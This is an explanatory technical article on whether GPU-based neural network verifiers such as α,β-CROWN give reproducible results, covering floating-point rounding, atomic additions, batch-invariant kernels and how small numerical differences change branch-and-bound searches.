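# Reproducibility of GPU-accelerated neural network verification

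## What a verification run computes and what it means to repeat one

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a neural network over a whole region of inputs. Engineers want its results as evidence for networks in aircraft and cars because it covers every input in the region, while testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. The strongest verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of small calculations at once. This parallelism can make two runs of the same program on the same question produce slightly different numbers, search in a different order, take different amounts of time and even end with different answers. How much these differences matter depends on what the run computes and on what people mean by repeating it.

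### The question and the three verdicts

A verification question consists of a network f, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write this as "for every input x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P describes the region and Q describes the acceptable outputs. Their example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance controller and the field's oldest benchmark. The network takes five measurements, including the distance to another aircraft and the angles between the two, and picks one of five advisories, ranging from strong turns to "clear of conflict". One property its engineers wrote down is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For image classifiers, a common property is local robustness,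 which means that the network's label for a given image stays the same under any change smaller than a set size.

The verifier returns "holds" if it has proved the property, "violated" if it has found a counterexample (a concrete input in the region for which the network breaks the property), and "unknown" otherwise, including when it reaches its time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance in the field's annual competition as a property, a network and a timeout. The competition awards ten points for a correct "holds" or "violated" and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict.

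A query in VNN-LIB, the standard format, describes a counterexample to the property being checked. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the verifier either judges the query unsatisfiable, which corresponds to "holds", or returns an input that satisfies it, which corresponds to "violated".

### Bounding and splitting, by hand

Take a network with one input and one ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

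f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.3, for x between −1 and 1.

The property is f(x) ≥ 0. It holds at the three points tested, where f(−1) = 0.8, f(0) = 0.3 and f(1) = 0.8, but these values don't prove that it holds at the points in between.

Verifiers use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the output by passing limits through the network layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and −0.5x lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the lower ends and the constant gives 0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, and adding the upper ends and the constant gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. So f(x) lies in [−0.2, 1.8]. That range contains both acceptable and unacceptable values, so the question stays undecided.

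The range is correct but too wide. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) requires a bounding method to compute a range that contains every value the function can take, but allows the range to contain other values too. The extra width here comes from adding two worst cases that cannot occur at the same x. ReLU(x) reaches its minimum of 0 only when x is zero or negative, while −0.5x reaches −0.5 only at x = 1. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this "dependency problem" with 2x − x on [0, 1], where plain intervals give [−1, 2] although the true range is [0, 1].

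Branch and bound handles an undecided question by splitting it into subproblems, bounding each one, and repeating this until every subproblem has a proof or one yields a counterexample. The natural place to split is at x = 0, where the ReLU switches.

- On [−1, 0] the ReLU outputs zero, so f(x) = −0.5x + 0.3, which lies in [0.3, 0.8].
- On [0, 1] the ReLU outputs x, so f(x) = x − 0.5x + 0.3. Plain intervals still give a lower limit of −0.2 here, because they treat x and −0.5x as unrelated. With the ReLU out of the way, though, the verifier can combine the two terms into 0.5x before it puts in any numbers, and then f(x) = 0.5x + 0.3 lies in [0.3, 0.8].

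Both halves have a lower limit of 0.3, the halves together cover the region, and the verdict is "holds".

A verifier that never combines terms could reach the same verdict by splitting the right half again at x = 0.5 and bounding the pieces with plain intervals, which gives lower bounds of 0.05 on [0, 0.5] and 0.3 on [0.5, 1]. This proof uses three subproblems instead of two and guarantees only f(x) ≥ 0.05, but it is an equally valid proof of f(x) ≥ 0.

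When the property is false, the order of the search matters more. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a small two-input network. The first bounding step gives a bound of −2.1 and a candidate counterexample. The verifier runs the network on that input and finds that the property holds, so the candidate is a false alarm. It splits the problem in two, gets a false alarm from each half, and splits both again. Of the four new subproblems, it proves two, gets another false alarm in the third, and finds a real counterexample in the fourth, so it stops. Visiting the branch that looks more likely to contain a counterexample first finds one with two fewer bounding steps.

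α,β-CROWN, the verifier that took first place in VNN-COMP 2026, combines the same two ingredients on a much larger scale, with limits that it tightens by numerical optimisation and with GPUs doing the bounding.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property is false. Some writers, including Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, also require every counterexample to be genuine. The first definition has the advantage of isolating the dangerous error, a false "holds", which hides a fault that testing will reveal only if someone happens to try an input that violates the property. A false counterexample sends an engineer looking for a fault that isn't there, but running the network on that input will usually expose the mistake.

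A verifier is complete if it settles every question in a finite amount of time. Plain interval bounds are incomplete, as the −0.2 above shows. Branch and bound can be complete, because once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is a linear function and the question is easy to settle. This can take a very long time, since a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N on-off patterns (*Learning to Split*, 2025). Fifty ReLUs allow more than 10^15. Good bounds let the verifier discard most of these patterns without checking them individually, but sometimes too many remain. In the report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of the verifier PyRAT describe it as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". Any real run has a time limit, and even a complete verifier returns "unknown"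 when it reaches that limit.

### Rounding, and which network the proof is about

The hand calculation used exact arithmetic. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The single-precision format, the usual one for neural networks, has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 therefore has no exact representation. It falls halfway between two neighbours, and the standard rule (round to nearest, and on a tie take the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero) turns it back into 2²⁴. Hence

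(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, whereas (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

The two lines add the same three numbers but group them differently, and the results differ because rounded addition is non-associative. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that double precision has enough digits to get the first sum right, but the same problem occurs in double precision at 2⁵³.

This variation comes from how a program arranges its operations, not from a hardware defect. NVIDIA stresses in a white paper on floating-point arithmetic that the IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each single addition or multiplication, so any compliant processor returns the same bits for it. NVIDIA's example is a sum of four products, which a program can add one after another or in pairs. Each arrangement gives the same result on every compliant system, but the two results can differ. GPUs add numbers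 in parallel and do not always group them the same way.

A difference in the last digits can directly change a verdict only if the margin is small enough. In the worked example the smallest value of f is 0.3, and no plausible rounding error will push that below zero. But suppose the property were f(x) ≥ 0.3. The constant 0.3 has no exact binary form. The nearest single-precision number is about a hundred-millionth too large, and the nearest double-precision number is slightly too small. So at x = 0 the network satisfies the property when its constant is in single precision and violates it when the constant is in double precision.

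That leaves the word "sound" ambiguous, because it can refer to the network in exact arithmetic or to the network as it runs. If a verifier always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, its limits enclose the exact output despite its own rounding errors. Szász and colleagues prove that this does not make it sound for the network as it runs, because a deployed network may add its numbers in an order the verifier did not consider. For example, if a neuron adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, its output is at least 0.5 in exact arithmetic but not on a single-precision machine that adds from left to right. The verifier cannot look up the right order because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not record one. Roy and colleagues make the choice between the two meanings explicit in VNN-LIB 2.0, where whoever writes the query can declare the numbers to be "real".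 By doing so, the writer permits the verifier to reason about exact arithmetic and acknowledges that the result may not hold for the running network.

### Four meanings of "the same result"

An assessor at a certification authority may have to rely on a verdict years after the run, when the GPU is out of production and its software is several versions old. A developer who says the result is reproducible could mean that a new run will reach the same verdict, that the original machine will return the same bits, that any machine will return those bits, or that someone can check the old result without repeating the search. The assessor needs to know which one the developer means, because achieving one does not guarantee all the others.

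Verdict stability means that every run returns the same verdict, even if the bounds, search path or running time differ. The two proofs in the worked example agree on the verdict and on little else. Some verifiers vary their search path on purpose. Zhang and colleagues offer a randomised version of their search, partly because repeated runs with different random seeds are more likely to find a counterexample. With a time limit, a run with one seed may then return "violated" where a run with another returns "unknown". This is inconvenient, but the two verdicts do not contradict each other. A switch between "holds" and "violated" is far more serious, because for the same network in the same arithmetic at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

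Run-to-run determinism means that every run with the same inputs, software, settings and GPU produces identical bits. It also ensures verdict stability on that setup, provided that no time limit decides when the search stops. The verdict can still be wrong, because a deterministic program with a bug repeats the same error. Determinism is also guaranteed only while the setup is unchanged, so an assessor who keeps the original GPU but lets its software update loses the guarantee. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites measurements on identical hardware in which changing the version of NVIDIA's GPU software shifted a network's accuracy.

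Cross-hardware determinism also requires identical bits on different GPU models, which is much harder to achieve. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model so that outsiders could recompute any step of the training and compare the bits. It warns that people often confuse the two kinds of determinism and that the "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software supplies only the same-machine kind. A different processor may group a sum differently. It may also compute a × b + c in one fused step, which rounds once, or in two steps, which round twice. NVIDIA gives an example where the fused step returns 2⁻⁴⁶ and the separate steps return 0, both correct under the standard. Donaghy and colleagues got identical bits from ordinary processors and from NVIDIA and Apple GPUs by writing their own library of operations, which forces one order and one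 rounding convention everywhere, with some loss of speed.

Replay means checking a recorded result again from its log, without repeating the search that found it. For a "violated" result, the log can contain just the counterexample. Anyone can run the network on that input and check the output, although an input very close to the boundary may pass on one machine and fail on another. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues made the check repeatable by fixing the software version and running it on a CPU, but they concede that no test of such borderline inputs is independent of the implementation.

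A "holds" result can't be confirmed by trying a single input, so the log has to record the proof. In the worked example it would need three entries: split at x = 0; on the left the ReLU outputs zero and the lower limit is 0.3; on the right the ReLU outputs x and the lower limit is 0.3. A checker confirms that the halves cover the region and that each limit follows. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split, how many others it tried or which GPU it ran on, so the four parts of run-to-run determinism (inputs, software, settings, GPU) need not be preserved, apart from the question itself. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a checker can be far simpler than a verifier, and that only the checker then has to be trusted. The log must still specify the exact question. Because the meaning of a network file depends on the version of its format, Roy and colleagues want every verification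 task to record both the ONNX and the VNN-LIB version, which people sometimes leave out.

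## Why the same sum can differ on a GPU

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the products, and bound propagation computes similar sums. A GPU speeds up a long sum by splitting it among many threads, which are streams of instructions that run in parallel, and then combining their partial sums. Since rounded addition is not associative, the last digits of the total depend on how the program combines the partial sums.

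### Three ways to add a long array

A hypothetical machine keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. From 1000 up, it can represent only multiples of ten, so it rounds 1000 + 4 down to 1000 but 1000 + 8 up to 1010. The exact total is 1012, and the closest number the machine can represent is 1010.

The shortest program gives each thread one number to add to a shared running total with an atomic addition. "Atomic" means the hardware finishes one thread's update before it starts the next, so no thread overwrites another's update. The threads add their numbers in the order they arrive. If the thread holding 1000 arrives first or second, the total is 1000, and if it arrives third or last, the total is 1010. *Deterministic Atomic Buffering* (Chou, Ng and colleagues) traces the changing order to the GPU's schedulers and memory. When a group of threads runs can depend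 on whether its data is already in the cache, which depends on what the GPU ran before.

A fixed tree sets in advance which numbers are added together. NVIDIA describes how CUB, its library of basic parallel algorithms, builds one. Each thread first adds a few numbers by itself. The threads of a warp, a group of 32, then pass their results to one another and add them. Next, the warps of a block, which has at most 1,024 threads, combine their results through shared memory. Finally, a second kernel (a program that the GPU runs as one unit) adds up the block totals. If two threads share the four numbers above, one computes 1000 + 4, which rounds to 1000, and the other computes 4 + 4 = 8. The total rounds to 1010 on every run, however long either thread takes. As Chou and colleagues point out, a tree must wait for all its numbers before it can start, whereas atomic additions can add each number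 as soon as a thread has computed it.

The tree is fixed only for a given type of GPU. According to NVIDIA's *cub::DeviceReduce* documentation, totals may differ between hardware generations, because CUB can divide the array into pieces of a different size on each. A GPU that had one thread add all four numbers from left to right would return 1000 every time.

The third method, a reproducible accumulator, makes the result independent of the order of addition. It divides the range of possible magnitudes into fixed bins and adds each number's digits to the bins they belong in. All values in a bin are multiples of the same unit, so they add without rounding, like whole numbers, in any order. The program rounds only at the end, when it combines the bins in a fixed sequence. In the example, 1000 goes into a high bin and the three fours go into a low one, where they add up to 12. The final addition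 gives 1012, which rounds to 1010 on any GPU.

With version 3.1 of its CUDA Core Compute Libraries (CCCL), the collection that contains CUB, NVIDIA lets programmers choose among these methods by naming a level of determinism:

| Level | Method | Same bits on the same GPU | Same bits on other GPU models |
|---|---|---|---|
| not_guaranteed | atomic additions | no | no |
| run_to_run (default) | fixed tree | yes | not always |
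| gpu_to_gpu | accumulator with three bins | yes | yes |

The least strict level is usually the fastest, especially for short arrays, where starting one kernel instead of two saves a noticeable share of the time. In NVIDIA's measurements on an H200, a data-centre GPU, the strictest level adds 20% to 30% to the running time for large arrays. It also has a tighter error bound than the usual method of adding in pairs. Using more bins would make it more accurate but slower.

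These levels apply only to reductions that a program requests through CUB, although NVIDIA plans to extend them to other algorithms. PyTorch, the machine-learning framework that α,β-CROWN runs on, normally sends its matrix multiplications to a separate NVIDIA library, cuBLAS. Most of a network's additions happen in those multiplications, so the gpu_to_gpu setting alone would not make a verifier deterministic across different hardware.

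In *Restoring Reproducibility to Lattice QCD* (2023), a conference talk on particle-physics simulations, Kate Clark reports that changing the order of addition can dramatically change how many iterations a solver needs. A difference in the last digit can therefore have a large effect on an iterative program's running time.

### How much atomics vary, and what replacing them costs

The most detailed measurements come from Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. They added up lists of random double-precision numbers before and after shuffling them. The two sums differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million. Differences this small can matter, because some tests in the chemistry program CP2K accept errors only up to 10⁻¹⁴. In single precision,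 the gaps between neighbouring numbers are about 500 million times wider than in double precision.

They then moved to GPUs and measured the relative variation

V = 1 − S_nd / S_d,

where S_d is the sum from a fixed tree and S_nd the sum from a program with atomics. The test set had 100 arrays of a million numbers each, and the atomic program added every array 10,000 times. In that program each block added its own numbers in a tree, and atomics only combined the block totals. The values of V approached a bell curve, whose centre and width depended on the numbers and on the GPU family. When every number went through an atomic addition, the distribution was not a bell curve. So anyone who sets a tolerance on the assumption that GPU variation is Gaussian noise may get it wrong. The largest deviation also grew with the length of the array, roughly as its square root for numbers drawn evenly from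 0 to 10 and faster for normally distributed ones.

Removing the atomics from a plain sum slowed it very little. The table gives the time in milliseconds for 100 sums of about 4.2 million double-precision numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs and one from AMD.

| Method | Repeats exactly | V100 | GH200 | Mi250X (AMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One atomic addition per number | no | 872.0 | 738.7 | not tested |
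| Tree in each block, atomics for block totals | no | 6.46 | 3.02 | 6.39 |
| Tree throughout | yes | 6.47 | 3.25 | 6.55 |
| Tree in each block, CPU adds block totals | yes | 6.49 | 3.23 | 6.28 |

Using one atomic addition per number is by far the slowest method, because the threads must update the same total one at a time. Among the fast methods, the full tree took 0.2% longer than the version with some atomics on the V100 and 7.8% longer on the GH200. On the AMD chip, the fastest method was deterministic. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that there is no good reason to use atomics for a plain parallel sum.

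Requiring a deterministic result can slow more complicated operations much more than it slows a plain sum. One example is PyTorch's index_add, which adds values to an array at positions taken from a list. Several values may go to the same position, and which ones do isn't known in advance. On an H100, index_add took 12.8 microseconds with atomics and 161 microseconds with PyTorch's deterministic kernel, more than twelve times as long.

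PyTorch's documentation lists operations whose results may vary from run to run. Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested them with 10,000 runs on an H100 over many sizes and settings, and only nine varied. Three were transposed convolutions, in one, two and three dimensions. One was cumsum, which computes running totals, and the other five (index_add, index_copy, index_put, scatter and scatter_reduce) write values to positions taken from a list. The average relative difference never exceeded about 5 × 10⁻⁶. For six of the nine, at least one setting produced no variation, and large inputs varied more than small ones, so a developer who checks repeatability on a small example can easily miss the variation. Transposed convolution matters most for verification because it is the natural way to carry bounds backwards through a convolutional layer.

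PyTorch has a switch that makes it use deterministic kernels, but its documentation was also unreliable about which functions support this. The documentation led the researchers to expect a result from a deterministic scatter_reduce, but they got an error. They warn that the list of deterministic functions may be wrong or incomplete. In a certification file, a statement that the deterministic option was turned on is therefore weaker evidence of reproducibility than repeated runs whose outputs were compared bit by bit.

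To see the effect on a whole network, they trained a small graph neural network, GraphSAGE, to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects using their text and citations. The only source of variation was index_add. A thousand training runs from identical starting points produced a thousand different sets of weights, although all the models reached a similar training error. With deterministic training and atomics only in inference (running the finished network), 12% of the output values differed between runs, by 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ on average. With atomics in both stages, the share rose to 21%. Only the inference figures are relevant to verification, which starts from a finished network. Deterministic inference took 3.92 milliseconds per input on the H100, compared with 2.17 with atomics.

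They also ran the same operations on an accelerator made by the company Groq. Its compiler schedules every cycle before the program starts, so the order of addition can't vary with thread timing. On this chip index_add took 12.0 microseconds, slightly less than on the H100 even with atomics, and one GraphSAGE inference took 0.066 milliseconds, about a thirtieth of the H100's best time. Hardware can evidently be both deterministic and fast. But two of the six authors worked for a Groq subsidiary, the test covered only inference, and a verifier written for NVIDIA GPUs would have to be ported to run on this chip.

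### Most GPU arithmetic repeats exactly

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, shows that most of what a network computes on a GPU is unaffected by the unpredictable order in which thousands of threads finish. That order is the common explanation for differing results, because changing the order of additions can change a sum. He multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

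Atomics are rare in this kind of work because a matrix multiplication computes many sums at once. A GPU can assign each of its cores a tile, a rectangular patch of the output, and that core computes every sum in the tile from beginning to end. The cores finish in an unpredictable order, but they never add to each other's totals, so the order has no effect. According to He, the forward pass of a language model, the computation from input to output, typically contains no atomic additions. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on writing GPU kernels with AI, also calls them uncommon there.

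Results change when the library switches to another kernel, and the shape of the data can trigger a switch. Suppose the output is 1,024 × 1,024 and the tiles are 128 × 128. That makes 64 tiles, while an H100 has 132 cores, so more than half of the cores would sit idle. To use them, the library may split each sum into parts, compute the parts on different cores and combine the partial sums in a fixed order. This method is called split-K. In the three-digit example, a kernel that adds the whole sum on one core always returns 1000, and one that splits it in two always returns 1010, so the result changes only when the program switches between them.

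The most common trigger for a different result is a change in batch size, the number of inputs that the GPU processes together. Horace He multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows that began with the same row. The two results for that row are mathematically equal, but the computed values differed by as much as 1,669.25. The test exaggerates the effect because each sum contains 4,096 positive and negative products, up to a million in size, that largely cancel, leaving rounding errors that are large relative to the total. Repeating the script on the same setup gives exactly the same difference.

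On a public server, the batch depends on how many other people are sending requests at the same time, so the server looks random to any one user even though every kernel in it is deterministic. Horace He sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large language model 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Two candidate words must have had nearly equal scores, and a tiny numerical difference changed which one came first.

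Even when a verifier has a machine to itself, it bounds many subproblems together in a batch, and the number waiting changes during the search. The same subproblem may therefore get slightly different bounds depending on how many others are in its batch.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A batch-invariant kernel returns the same bits for an input regardless of batch size. The order in which it adds numbers may depend on that input but not on the others in the batch. For matrix multiplication, He's solution is to compile one configuration and use it for every shape. This is inefficient for small batches, where a smaller tile or a split sum would be faster, and loses about 20% of cuBLAS's speed overall.

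Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones, is harder, because the sums grow with the length of the text and often need splitting. The usual method divides each sum evenly into as many parts as it takes to fill the GPU. A sum of 1,000 terms might be split into four parts of 250, but with more requests in the batch, two parts of 500 might be enough, and the grouping would change. He fixes the size of the parts instead of their number. With parts of 256 terms, a sum of 1,000 terms always splits into three full parts and one of 232.

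With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels in He's unpolished version were slower than the standard software. A test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after improvements to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach later that month.

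Later measurements of the slowdown range from a few percent to a factor of ten. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference with "minimal performance overhead". For generating text, its developers wrote two kernels for different situations and made both add in the same order. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger slowdowns in the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs. Compared with the standard settings, each output token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long in SGLang and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM.

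Xin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to these modes using a single conservative kernel for each operation. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so the batch affects their results only by changing which kernel the program chooses. Their system analyses the code that selects kernels, finds the few values that let the batch influence the selection, and replaces them with constants. When tuned for each workload, the system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

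They also found that an engineer can't tell from the source code which kernels give identical results. In one model, two tile widths for the same attention kernel gave different results for 31 of 32 output probabilities. In another, 18 configurations of a different operation all matched bit for bit. An engineer has to run both kernels and compare the outputs to find out whether switching changes the results.

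Another approach keeps the standard kernels and makes the batches uniform. Most matrix-multiplication kernels give an input the same result at any position in a batch, provided the batch size stays the same. A program can therefore pad every batch to one size with dummy inputs, which is the idea behind *CoRun* (2026). A verifier could pad its batches of subproblems in the same way, but this would waste some computation whenever few subproblems are waiting. All the timings above come from language models, whose matrices and batches differ from a verifier's, so they give only a rough idea of how much a verifier would slow down.

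### What has to stay fixed

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at repeatability as an arms control problem. If rival countries agree to limit AI development, an inspector may want to rerun a computation to check that a data centre did what its owner declared. If GPU results varied randomly, the owner could use that to excuse any mismatch. The December 2025 post *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* reported tests of dozens of setups, and nearly all gave bit-for-bit identical results when the settings stayed the same.

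*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the full account. Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud providers, ran standard language-model software without turning on any deterministic settings, and measured the distance between the internal values or output probabilities of repeated runs. When the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were all fixed, the distance was exactly zero. Different physical cards of the same model also agreed, which rules out manufacturing differences as a cause.

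The exceptions were some quantised models, whose weights are stored as small integers to save memory. Cankaya traced the problem to a kernel that converts the integers back and adds partial results with atomics. One of these models, Qwen 3 8B, gave identical results each time with a faster conversion kernel, but its results varied when Cankaya turned that kernel off and the software fell back on the one with atomics. The atomics were the only source of truly random arithmetic in the experiments.

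Other changes had consistent effects:

- Adding inputs to the batch usually changed the result for the first one, but what those inputs contained never mattered. While the model was reading its prompt, the effect disappeared for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the library settled on the same kernels for every batch size. (The 2025 post had listed batch size in this phase as having no effect at all.) When the model was generating text, neighbouring sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results.
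- Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed nothing on an A100. Moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, as small differences accumulated from layer to layer. Cankaya attributes this to the newer library's choice of different kernels.
- Splitting the model so that each GPU handled complete layers had no effect. Splitting individual layers across GPUs did, because it divides the sums.

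Updating the software on the same hardware can therefore change a result by far more than the last digit, at least in a deep network that uses low-precision numbers.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding step by step on a CPU. For one type of layer, it reproduced every intermediate value from four GPU models, and for an attention layer, it matched all 71 million values compared. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces NVIDIA matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. These exact matches would be impossible if the GPU's arithmetic were random.

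Cankaya says that to reproduce a run that doesn't use atomics, an inspector needs a record of the GPU model, the exact weights, the division of work among GPUs, the versions of all software including custom kernels, and the batch size at every forward pass. The first four normally stay constant during a run, so a developer can record them once. Batch size can change at every pass, but logging it takes only one integer per pass.

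## How small differences spread through an α,β-CROWN run

A difference in the last digit of a sum usually stays small while the verifier is only doing arithmetic. It can grow when the verifier uses the sum to decide what to do next, either by choosing the larger of two numbers or by checking whether a number is above zero, because two runs may then take different paths.

α,β-CROWN makes such comparisons at almost every stage. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the usual order of a run. The program begins with an attack, which is a quick search for a counterexample. If the attack fails, the program bounds the network once over the whole region. If those limits don't settle the question, it starts branch and bound and continues until it has an answer or has used up its budget.

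How much a run can vary depends on its settings. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, offers an interface to the verifier, and its option list, *networkVerificationOptions*, gives a default for nearly every setting. The software fills in these defaults only when the run starts, and some depend on the chosen algorithm, so the options a user saves beforehand don't include them. A certification file would need the values used in the run.

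### The attack

The attack uses projected gradient descent. The program picks random inputs in the region, moves them step by step towards breaking the property, and pulls back any that leave the region. MathWorks gives defaults of 64 random starts and 100 steps.

A different seed produces different starting points, so one run may hit a small pocket of counterexamples that another misses. Fixing the seed fixes the starting points but not the gradients, which are sums over the network and can differ in their last digits. Missing a counterexample does not make a later proof wrong. The program attacks again during branch and bound, where the smaller regions can make a counterexample easier to find, as Li and colleagues point out. A run with unlucky starting points may therefore return "violated" later, or run out of time and return "unknown". Two runs that find counterexamples may also return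 different ones, both genuine.

Software built around the verifier can make the seed harder to control. CTRAIN, a separate package for training and verifying networks, has a function that runs α,β-CROWN and accepts a seed. In the code shown in CTRAIN's *abCROWN* documentation, the function prints the seed but doesn't include it in the verifier's configuration. An engineer who called it with ten different seeds to test whether verdicts were stable would get ten runs with the same seed setting.

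### First limits and the slope α

CROWN, the bounding method that gives the verifier its name, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

Every such α gives a valid lower line because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. To get a lower bound on f, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its lower line where the ReLU's weight is positive and with its upper line where the weight is negative. When it reaches the inputs, it has a linear function that never exceeds f and whose minimum over the input box is easy to compute.

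In the worked example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.3 on [−1, 1], the ReLU has a positive weight, so

f(x) ≥ αx − 0.5x + 0.3 = (α − 0.5)x + 0.3.

The right-hand side is lowest at one end of the interval, where it equals 0.3 − |α − 0.5|. With α = 0 or α = 1, this lower bound is −0.2, no better than with plain intervals. Any α from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a lower bound of at least zero and proves f(x) ≥ 0 without a split. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives 0.3, the true minimum.

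α-CROWN searches for a good α by treating the lower limit as a quantity to maximise. The library that computes the verifier's bounds is auto_LiRPA, and according to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, it starts each α at 0 or 1, depending on how steep the upper line is. It then improves α with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. MathWorks' defaults are an initial step size of 0.1 that shrinks by 2% per iteration. In the example, α would go from 0 to 0.1, 0.198 and 0.294, and the limit from −0.2 to −0.1, −0.002 and 0.094. Three steps prove the property and two just miss.

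Adam can magnify a rounding difference. It divides each gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so its first step is about the same size whether the gradient is 1 or a millionth. Suppose the contributions to the gradient of one α cancel exactly, but rounding leaves a millionth in one run and minus a millionth in another. If α starts at 0, it moves to about 0.1 in the first run and stays at 0 in the second, because the program does not let it go negative. The bound hardly changes at first, since a tiny gradient means it barely depends on this α. But the two runs compute their next gradients at different values of α.

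Two features of auto_LiRPA affect how much the runs differ. By default, it keeps the best bounds found in the second half of the iterations, so a bad last step doesn't worsen the result. It can also stop early after ten iterations without improvement, and a difference in the last digit may decide whether an iteration counts as an improvement. Both auto_LiRPA and the MathWorks interface have a switch for deterministic algorithms, which is off by default in the MathWorks interface.

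The lines also require limits l and u for the input of every ReLU. The program computes these inner limits the same way, treating each neuron as if it were the output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Beta-CROWN* that recomputing all of them for every subproblem was too slow, so for the networks they tested, the program computed them once, before the first split, and then updated only the limits of the neurons it had split. Any difference in the first limits therefore carries over into every subproblem.

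A tiny difference can also change how the program classifies a neuron. If l is computed as exactly zero, the ReLU needs no approximation, but if it is just below zero, the ReLU gets its own α and becomes a candidate for splitting. For some very small networks, Wang and colleagues also use a conventional solver on the CPU to tighten inner limits, which takes 80% of the time budget. A slower machine may complete less of this tightening and start its search with wider limits.

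### Choosing what to split

If the lower bound stays below zero, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into two subproblems, which its documentation calls domains. It can split on a neuron, with the ReLU on in one subproblem and off in the other, or cut the input region in half.

BaBSR chooses a neuron by quickly estimating how much each possible split would improve the bound and taking the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes bounds for both halves of each split, and picks the candidate with the largest actual improvement. MathWorks lists a variant, kfsb, as the default, with a shortlist of three candidates. By default, kfsb scores each candidate by the weaker of its two halves. Near-ties can affect both which neurons make the shortlist and which one is chosen.

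Rounding can change the search when two neurons have nearly equal scores. Suppose a hypothetical subproblem has a lower bound of −0.475. Splitting neuron A would give halves with bounds of 0.05 and −0.1, and splitting neuron B would give −0.1 for both. Each neuron's score is the improvement in its weaker half, which is 0.375 for both in exact arithmetic. In single precision, a different order of addition can move one score to the next number above, about 0.37500003, so either neuron can score higher.

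- In one run A scores 0.37500003 and B scores 0.375, so the program splits A. One half is proved already. The program splits the other half on B and proves both pieces. Counting the original question, it has bounded five subproblems.
- In another run the scores swap places, so the program splits B. Neither half is proved, and it has to split both on A before it can prove the four pieces. It has bounded seven subproblems.

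Both runs return "holds". In a larger search, each additional subproblem may need many splits of its own, so one swap near the top of the tree can add far more than two bounding steps.

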